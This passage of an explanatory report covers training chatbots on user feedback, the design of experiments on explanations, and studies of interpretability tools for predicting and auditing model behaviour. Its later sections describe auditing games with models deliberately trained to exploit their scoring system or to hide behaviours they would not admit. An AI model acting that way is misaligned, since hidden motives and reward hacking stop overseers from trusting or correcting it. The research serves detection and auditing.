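| Reaction | How a developer can train on it | What the training data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A rating, such as a thumbs-down | Train a model to predict ratings, or fine-tune the chatbot only on answers that users liked | What was wrong, and what a better answer would contain |
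| A preference for a fuller answer over the simplified one | Train a model to score the fuller answer higher | The reason for the choice, and whether either answer was good |
| A written correction: "Include the interest rate" | Have a model revise the answer, then train on the new version or on the preference for it over the old one | Which other users and questions the correction applies to |
| A correction of the explanation: "I'm not uneducated" | No standard method; the developer has to design examples or a penalty | The link between the estimate and the answer, if the developer keeps only the new answer |

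A common way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called labellers choose between two responses, and the developer trains a reward model to give the chosen response a higher score. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the reward model's usual loss for one choice as

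loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ again gives a probability. If the simplified answer scores 1.0 and the fuller one 1.5, the reward model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If training widens the gap to 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13.

The formula doesn't include the user's reason for the choice. The user wanted the interest rate, but the fuller answer was probably also longer, so the reward model can reduce its loss just as well by rewarding length. Direct preference optimisation, another common method, skips the reward model but trains on the same kind of pairs, so it has the same problem.

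A written correction preserves more of the user's reason, but the developer still has to decide how widely it applies. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Training on that correction could lead the model to give everyone vegan recipes. The researchers used a language model to sort critical comments from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as comments that should apply to every user who asked the same question.

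A correction of the explanation could help here because it identifies a cause that may affect many answers. The developer could write hundreds of prompts in which users mention leaving school early, and train the chatbot to prefer full answers to all of them. The developer could also penalise the model during training whenever the education feature changes its vocabulary. Both options rely on the explanation being right, and would correct the wrong thing if the chatbot was really copying the user's plain style.

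### Why users seldom give useful feedback

Few users give specific feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in about 4% of them. Much of it was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex tasks such as coding and research. They identified four barriers, each caused partly by the chatbot and partly by the user. In long conversations, the chatbot loses track of the goal, and users start again instead of explaining what went wrong. The chatbot invents facts, and users in a hurry don't check them. It rarely asks what a user meant, and users struggle to put the problem into words. It also gives too much or too little information, and users repeat the request with hardly any added detail.

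One participant said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". An interface that displays "low education" could help such a user by naming the problem. It would help less with people who do not check facts, because an explanation is one more thing to check. Most of the inexperienced participants didn't even know they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, an interface with six aids designed to lower these barriers. Twenty people used it for one task and ordinary ChatGPT for another, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The study measured only the feedback, so it doesn't show how much training on that feedback would improve a model.

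### What users notice that models miss

Developers would hardly need users to report a chatbot's mistakes if it could find and fix them all itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by asking models to improve flawed answers with and without a user's feedback. For one set of tests, they took 500 good answers and made four flawed versions of each, each with a different type of error. In one example, they removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Another set of tests used 1,000 answers that real users had criticised.

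| Flawed answers | Model making the revision | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real criticism | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real criticism | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, including when the stronger model revised answers that real users had criticised, but the figures for real criticism are less reliable. An AI judge decided whether each revision dealt with the user's complaint, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. The kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement; for the inserted errors, it was 0.81. A model that sees a complaint can also satisfy the judge by doing what the user asked, even if the user was wrong.

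The experiment also showed how good feedback can be lost after a user gives it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases of real criticism in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. They then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

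Developers often use AI judges to decide which answers to train on. In this case, the judge would often discard the improvement that the user's comment made possible. It would be safer to give the judge the comment and ask whether the new answer resolves it, but the low kappa means that this check needs human review too.

### How beliefs about a model change preferences

Even a careful user can give harmful feedback if they misjudge what the model can do. Most RLHF methods assume that labellers judge only the behaviour they see, or that they compare it with perfect behaviour. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that people's preferences also depend on how well they expect the model to behave after training.

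In their example, a labeller compares two routes for a self-driving car. One is short but runs along the edge of a cliff, and the other is longer and stays well away from it. A labeller who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short route. If a car trained on that preference can't follow the route precisely, it may go over the edge.

A simpler version of the problem shows how the preference changes. Suppose that a safe action ends the task with a score of 0. A risky action leads to another choice, where the right decision scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. If the agent makes the wrong decision with probability p, the risky action is worth, on average,

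(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

A labeller who believes p is 0.1 values the risky action at 0.8 and prefers it. If p is actually 0.6 after training, the action is worth −0.2, and the agent would do better with the safe one. A labeller who underestimates the agent trains it to avoid risks it could handle.

Dandekar and colleagues express the probability that a labeller prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

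P(A over B) = σ(α[S(A) − S(B)]).

S adds up how much better each action is than what the agent would do on average in the same situation, assuming the agent later behaves as the labeller expects. Later actions get less weight. α controls how consistently the labeller picks the better option. With α = 1, the optimistic labeller has a 69% chance of preferring the risky action, compared with 45% for a labeller with accurate beliefs.

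The best belief for a labeller to hold is the one that leads to the best agent that training can produce. They should assume perfect behaviour only if the agent could learn it, for example from unlimited preferences without mistakes. For a simplified case, Dandekar and colleagues prove that

score with the labeller's belief ≥ score with the best belief − δ ÷ (1 − γ).

Here δ is the largest error in the labeller's estimates of an action's value, and γ, which is less than 1, is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the mistaken belief loses at most 5 points. The proof assumes that labellers compare single actions and never make a careless choice. It also treats each situation separately, so it doesn't cover neural networks, where training on one situation changes behaviour in others.

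They also simulated labellers and agents on a grid with two cliffs. Each agent moved at random some of the time, and the labellers made assumptions about how often.

| Agent's random moves | Average score if labellers assume none | Average score if labellers assume the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped slightly with the two clumsiest agents but did worse than optimistic ones with the agent that moved at random 10% of the time. Underestimating a perfect agent did more harm. Its score fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49 when labellers assumed that it sometimes moved at random. The simulation therefore supports telling labellers about a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

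To see whether beliefs affect real people's preferences, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

The final analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash supported cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This effect size means that, for one person picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash supported it more was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

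The experiment shows that a short video can change preferences, but its evidence about beliefs is less direct. People who had seen the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's skills, which fits the theory, but the video may also have made them more cautious about driving in general. The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, and excluded 113 of the 259 people for failing quality checks. They didn't train a car on the preferences, so they can't say whether either video would have led to better driving.

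The theory matters most for tasks with several steps. If an AI agent proposes to edit a live database directly, a user might approve because this is faster than working on a copy. Whether that is wise depends on how reliably the agent will carry out the later steps. A layered explanation could help by showing where the agent is likely to fail, but a persuasive one could give the user false confidence, as GPT-4's explanations did in Hong and Roth's study.

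Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the current model's behaviour before asking for preferences. A developer who showed labellers only the model's successes would be manipulating them.

### Changing how people compare behaviour

An RLHF algorithm has to assume something about how people choose, and it can learn the wrong goal if the assumption is false. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumption, whereas researchers usually try to find an assumption that fits people better.

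Participants in one study compared short paths in a delivery game. The vehicle lost one point per move, gained one per coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One rule, called partial return, favours the path with the higher score so far. Another, called regret, favours the path with the smaller loss compared with perfect play, which in most versions of this game is the path that allows the higher final score.

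Suppose one path collects three coins in three moves but heads away from the destination. Its score is 0, and the best final score still possible is 42. A second path collects no coins but heads straight for the destination, so its score is −3 and the best final score still possible is 45. The first path is better when judged by partial return but worse when judged by regret.

The researchers showed the relevant score beside each path, trained people to use one of the rules, or changed the wording of the question. They then measured how often people's choices matched the intended rule.

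| Intervention | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then comparing paths in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then comparing paths in a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

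The figure before each arrow comes from a group that did not get the intervention. Displaying the score had the most consistent effect, but it isn't practical outside an experiment because the software can calculate the score only if it already knows the goal that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training is practical, but learning the regret rule and then a new game seems to have tired people. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about ten points, but asking about "better decision-making" did not raise agreement with regret.

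The groups for training and rewording were small, so a few unusual participants could have changed those results. In most experiments, the algorithm learned a good strategy more often from the influenced choices than from the others. Training people to use partial return in the same game was an exception, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of that rule.

More consistent answers may also be less sincere. People trained to use partial return rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. If a developer trains people to apply a rule they only sometimes agree with, the data will suit the algorithm better but may be a less accurate record of what people want.

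Most preference data for chatbots compare single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the rules largely disappears in such comparisons. Wording could still matter for other reasons. Users might choose the fuller explanation more often when asked "Which answer would better help you decide whether to take the loan?" than when asked "Which do you prefer?" A developer should test such a question before relying on it. In a version of the delivery game with an element of chance, one reworded question shifted people's choices significantly toward a rule the researchers had not intended.

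### Checking feedback before training on it

Once a developer has thousands of preferences, nobody can review them all. Min and colleagues use influence functions to find those most likely to do harm. The developer first collects a small set of trusted choices, then estimates how the reward model's loss on that set would change if one of the other choices counted slightly more in training. For a choice d, the estimate is

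influence(d) = −∇L(trusted)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(d).

The symbol ∇ stands for how quickly a loss changes as each of the reward model's weights changes. L is the total loss on the trusted choices. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far one extra example would move the weights. A choice with positive influence makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

Min and colleagues looked for choices that favoured length over quality, using a trusted set in which the better response was also concise. They applied it to Anthropic's helpfulness data, a public set of human preferences, and asked people to check the 100 choices flagged as most harmful. People judged 47 of these to be wrong, 38 to be right and 15 to be ties, compared with 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. Since some flagged choices were right, a developer should review them before deleting any.

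The trusted set can be small but has to resemble the data being checked. In a test with deliberately altered labels, about 50 trusted examples were enough to detect the alterations accurately. When the trusted examples came from another dataset, the detection score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, where guessing scores 0.5. A developer who wants to check feedback on loan explanations should therefore collect trusted choices about similar conversations.

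Min and colleagues also explored using influence scores to guide labellers. They simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. An algorithm compared Bob's most helpful and most harmful choices and adjusted his weights. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his choices rose by only 2.2%. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether real labellers could understand the scores or would change their minds because of them.

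Influence scores identify suspicious choices but not what they have in common. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find patterns shared across choices. For each pair of responses, a separate model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the autoencoder breaks the difference between the lists into a few features. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how that feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

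In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were harmful, so training on these choices could teach a model to comply with harmful requests. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. The annotators mostly leaned left or centre politically, and the examples suggested that they simply found the topic irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

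Movva and colleagues then acted on the finding about refusals by reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena choices where the feature was strongest and retraining a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other areas. The new reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, but the improvement is good evidence that describing feedback can help developers correct it.

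Some unusual preferences are legitimate, however. Most annotators in one dataset preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer who treated the minority's choices as errors would make the chatbot worse for them. The same applies to explanations of loan interest, since some people want the short version.

### Earlier work on correcting explanations

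Researchers had already trained simpler models on people's corrections of explanations. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) covers 15 studies, most of which involved sorting texts into categories. In a typical study, people saw which words had influenced a model's decision and marked those that should not have mattered. In a 2016 experiment, researchers removed the marked words from the training data and retrained the model over three rounds, and the model did better on new texts after each round.

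Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the ways developers can use feedback into three groups: adjusting a model's weights directly, correcting its training data, and changing the training process, for example by disabling a feature. They warn that a series of corrections to individual predictions can make a model worse overall and advise combining feedback from many people.

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested how explanations and feedback affect users. They asked 180 people to review 20 emails that a simple model had classified as about hockey or baseball. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some could correct the model's label, some could suggest better words, and the rest could give no feedback. The model was correct about 76% of the time.

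Explanations made people more frustrated with this weak model and less willing to trust it, because they exposed its poor reasoning. Being able to give feedback made people less frustrated and more willing to trust it. In a second experiment, with 180 people and a model that was about 94% accurate, explanations did not significantly affect frustration.

After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the weak model. Corrected labels raised its accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and suggested words raised it by 9.7. Seeing an explanation before giving feedback made a difference of less than 0.2 points. Explanations therefore changed how people felt but didn't make their feedback more useful. This may be because almost everyone could already tell hockey from baseball and think of useful words. Chatbot users can't guess that the model has estimated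 their education, so an explanation might help them more.

Even among people who could give no feedback, 53% wrongly expected the weak model to correct one of its earlier mistakes. A chatbot with a correction button should therefore tell users whether a correction affects only the current conversation or may also help train a later model.

Correcting the training data works for any kind of model, including large language models, but adjusting weights by hand does not carry over to them. In the hockey model, each word had its own weight for each sport, and the researchers could raise or lower it by 20%. A large language model has no single weight for "users who left school early". Only two of the 15 studies in the survey used pretrained language models, and these were small models such as BERT, used to classify text.

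One earlier study did use people's reactions to a model's internal features to change the model. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, researchers in 2020 showed people recruited online what a small neural network's learned features responded to, then disabled the features those people considered irrelevant and retrained the network. This worked better for obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than for subtle ones.

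None of the studies described here explained a modern chatbot's internal state to users, collected their corrections and retrained the chatbot on them. Chen and colleagues' dashboard let users correct the chatbot's internal estimates, but the corrections only steered individual answers. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, people's feedback on rationales also changed only the next answer. Movva and colleagues come closest, but researchers rather than users made the corrections, the features described the text of the responses rather than the chatbot's activations, and only a reward model was retrained. It is therefore unknown whether a chatbot would improve more from users who report "it assumed I was uneducated" than from users who just ask for the interest rate.

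## Testing whether an explanation helps

A layered explanation is worth building only if people do better with it than with ordinary remedies. For example, the person asking about loan interest could improve the answer by typing "include the interest rate". Testing whether the explanation helps more requires an experiment that compares it fairly with such remedies.

### Designing the experiment

The researcher should first name the action the explanation is meant to improve. "Understand the chatbot" is too vague to score. For the loan chatbot, the action could be getting a fuller answer and using it to choose the cheaper of two loans. If the researcher sets the terms of both loans, they know which choice is right and can score it. The task should also be hard enough that some people fail without help, because a task that everyone completes, as in the SemanticLens study, can't show which tool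 is better.

The comparison group needs the same time and the same chatbot, including the freedom to ask follow-up questions and reword the prompt. If this group sees only a fixed answer, the measured effect of the explanation will include gains that come from having a second try.

A good design also includes explanations that should not help:

| Group | What people get besides the chatbot | What the group is for |
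|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nothing | Shows how well people do unaided |
| Real explanation | "Your remark about school led the chatbot to assume you had little education, so it left out the rate" | Shows the uplift over ordinary use |
| Explanation from another case | An equally long account of an answer about holidays | Shows what extra text does by itself |
| False explanation | "The chatbot left out the rate because you mentioned a van" | Shows how much harm a convincing mistake does |

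The false explanation has to match the real one in length, layout and tone, or people may reject it because of its style. If it works as well as the real one, people probably benefited from being prompted to look again. The researcher should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

Software should assign people to groups at random, and the analysis should keep them in those groups even if they never open the explanation. Otherwise, the analysis compares people who were curious enough to open it with everyone else. Practical problems can weaken the randomisation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from either another participant or a language model. If no human partner appeared within three minutes, the software moved the person to the language-model group. Of the 141 people in that group, 66 were moved there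 this way, and they may have differed from the rest, for example by taking part at quieter times.

The main measure should be the result of the action, in this case whether people choose the cheaper loan. Confidence is worth recording too, because a rise in confidence among people who chose wrongly is a warning sign.

Finally, the researcher should report separate results for cases where the explanation or the chatbot is wrong. In Shu and colleagues' experiment on spotting AI-written posts, people who saw only the posts judged 55.0% of the human-written ones and 45.4% of the AI-written ones correctly. Hints from all five comparison methods raised accuracy on human-written posts, to between 59.9% and 63.3%. With three of the five, accuracy on AI-written posts fell to between 42.4% and 44.9%. The fall could be chance, but averages across both kinds of post would have shown only a small improvement.

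*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) offers a measure for this purpose:

false trust = wrong answers that the user judged correct ÷ all answers that the user judged correct.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts 80 answers and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. In one experiment with 25 people per group, participants accepted more answers after seeing a model's reasoning or its explanation. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave the case both for and against the answer. A user who rejects almost everything can score well on this measure, so researchers should also count the correct answers that people reject.

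### Explanations of the wrong forecast

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations taken from another case, with language models as the readers. A forecasting program predicted a household's electricity use in each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, turned the program's input attributions into fluent explanations. The same two models then read the explanations and estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges.

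| What the reader saw besides the data | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| An explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| An explanation of a different week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Real explanations raised confidence significantly, while the increase from other weeks' explanations narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having any text raises confidence, regardless of its content. Their results are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the study may have been too small to detect a real difference between the two kinds of explanation.

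In another of their experiments, the explanations clearly did harm. They altered the past consumption figures that the program relied on, so that its forecasts no longer reflected real use, and asked the readers whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations described the false figures as if they made sense, and the readers caught 15% of the unreliable forecasts with them, compared with 30% without them.

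On unaltered weeks, the readers correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without explanations and 98.3% with them. The explanations therefore made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable. If only one forecast in 20 were bad, the readers' overall accuracy would rise from 91.8% to 94.1%, and a company that looked only at that figure would conclude that its explanations worked.

### How many answers are enough

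Detecting a small gain takes a very large experiment. Suppose people predict a chatbot's answers correctly 61% of the time without an explanation, about as often as the 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study. Suppose also that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of finding a gain when there is none (5% significance).

Let p be the baseline accuracy, d the gain and n the number of independent answers in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is about

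√(2p(1 − p) ÷ n).

To meet both conditions, d has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a rule of thumb:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ d².

With p = 0.61, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes roughly 9,500 answers per group, and a gain of 10 points takes about 380. A more exact formula gives slightly smaller numbers. Because d is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of answers needed.

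Answers from the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The experiment then needs about 930 people per group to detect a 2-point gain, or 37 for a 10-point gain. Questions vary too, so results from 20 questions may not hold for other questions. Shu and colleagues used 678 posts and a statistical model that allowed for differences among people and among posts.

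The experiment had about 2,100 answers per condition on average, which would have been enough to detect a gain of about 4 points if the answers had been independent. The gain from the trained hints was well above that. With the untrained hints, the gain was one point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in an experiment of this size.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Testing with AI agents is much cheaper. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues used a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to test whether tools that read activations help an agent predict a model's behaviour. CHIVE collects odd behaviour from ordinary use and identifies its cause in four steps.

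1. **Sample.** The system runs the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Gemma's mistake about the random-number function, mentioned earlier, appeared in 26 of 30. The screening model also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
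3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error to 1 in 30.
4. **Verify.** A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the tests described here, the researchers kept only investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

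The other edits to the animation prompt show how the agent ruled out competing explanations.

| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | About 17% |
| Rename only "min" | About 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | About 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | About 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | About 73% |
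| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | About 43% |

The error depended mainly on having two names that together suggested the limits of a range, and the surrounding code made little difference. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the edits into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded anything in between. With 30 responses before and after the edit, the standard error of the change can be as large as 13 points, so a single cut-off at 30 would have mislabelled many claims.

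The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

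| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions worse. The researchers got the same result on a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, and without the filters they had used to remove vague or unreliable claims. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool, and that didn't help either.

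The tools changed the predictor's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. In one case, Gemma was explaining a line of code from a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of the line, which led the predictor to the right answer. In another, Gemma looked up a streaming channel that the user had never mentioned, using a name copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

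The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The predictor saw a description stating that one caused the other for only 3 of these claims (0.6%). Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation. The NLA also made the predictor more likely to answer "no effect", which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false ones from 74% to 81%.

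The researchers had more success when they used the experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured result. This improved the predictions of both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts. Both scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted by reading the conversation. The larger model had conducted its own investigations, so it can't have improved just by learning from a stronger model.

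Some of the skill carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. When a user gave an opinion about a Reddit story, Qwen3-8B had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes, so its accuracy was 50%. Training raised this to about 87%. The larger model improved less, from 50% to about 56%, because it still seldom answered yes.

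Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behaviour as accurately as their own. Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Users can benefit from accurate predictions wherever they come from, but a user who asks "why did you do that?" needs more than a yes or no. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

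### Finding behaviour that researchers trained in

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where an investigator has to find a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit its scoring system. The investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

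That is a large relative gain, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but favours tools that read activations. The rule change can't explain the whole gain, because SAEs also read activations and did not help. The NLA mainly helped the investigator connect the individual habits to the motive, and didn't help it find many more habits. When the investigator could search only the early training documents, it did well by searching alone, and the researchers describe the NLA as "almost a distraction".

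*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a broader test, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. The researchers trained some versions on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

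| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three unusual ways of prompting the model, tested separately | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three methods, with another AI writing many prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three prompting methods requires access to the model's activations. The first forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, the second has it write the user's next message, and the third has it continue a piece of plain text.

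Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. For models trained on documents and with the weaker method against confessions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. In one favourable case, the investigator found a hidden attitude in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the attitude in 15 runs with each of two prompting methods that used another AI to write the prompts.

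Tools often produced relevant evidence without improving the investigator's success, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the investigator left tools unused. It never tried plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it did use a tool, it often chose prompts unlikely to reveal much, which is why having another AI write them helped.

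Tools also distracted the investigator. In runs where it read the other auditing agent's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as in runs with chat alone. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to pursue suspicions taken from them. Steering toward honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false confessions.

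In other runs, the investigator saw good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion or none. SAE features pointed directly to one model's behaviour on programming tasks, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries described the behaviour plainly, but the investigator mistook it for a different one.

An experiment with people should record whether they opened the explanation, what they thought it meant and what they did next. If the loan explanation fails because nobody opens the panel, a better SAE won't solve the problem.

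### Why the results conflict

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the CHIVE result and concludes that current tools for reading a model's internals give AI investigators no clear gains. That conclusion is too broad, given the gains in the auditing games. There are at least three possible reasons why the results differ.

The most convincing explanation is that deliberately training a model on one narrow behaviour can make related concepts active even in unrelated conversations. An investigator can then look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the text. In CHIVE, the cause was usually already in the prompt, so a description of the activations mostly repeated what the predictor could read. The AuditBench results support this explanation, because the same tools helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

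The studies also differed in what the investigator could do. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not edit the prompt or steer the model, because either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. In the auditing games, the investigator could follow up a vague hint by questioning the model. Most developers can do this too, so CHIVE may underestimate how useful the tools are in practice. But following up a hint doesn't guarantee success, as the AuditBench investigator's false leads show.

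The tasks also differed, because an auditor has to come up with a suspicion, whereas the CHIVE predictor only had to judge one. A tool could be good at suggesting possibilities and poor at confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this using four cases in which an NLA had pointed researchers to a cause, including the model that answered in Russian. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's answer was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

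This suggests that developers may not need an NLA to suggest a likely cause once they have noticed a strange behaviour. However, the test had only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. It also doesn't cover hidden motives that nobody has noticed.

None of these studies varied one of the three factors while keeping the others fixed. A researcher could do so by giving agents a natural error, such as Gemma's mistake about the range, and a budget of five prompt edits. If agents with an NLA found the cause more often than agents without one, the limits on access or the prediction task would explain CHIVE's result better than the natural origin of the behaviour does.

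CHIVE is also only a proxy for the cases where such tools matter most. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename the parameters and observe the effect, but no simple edit shows whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a possible test.

### AI investigators and human users

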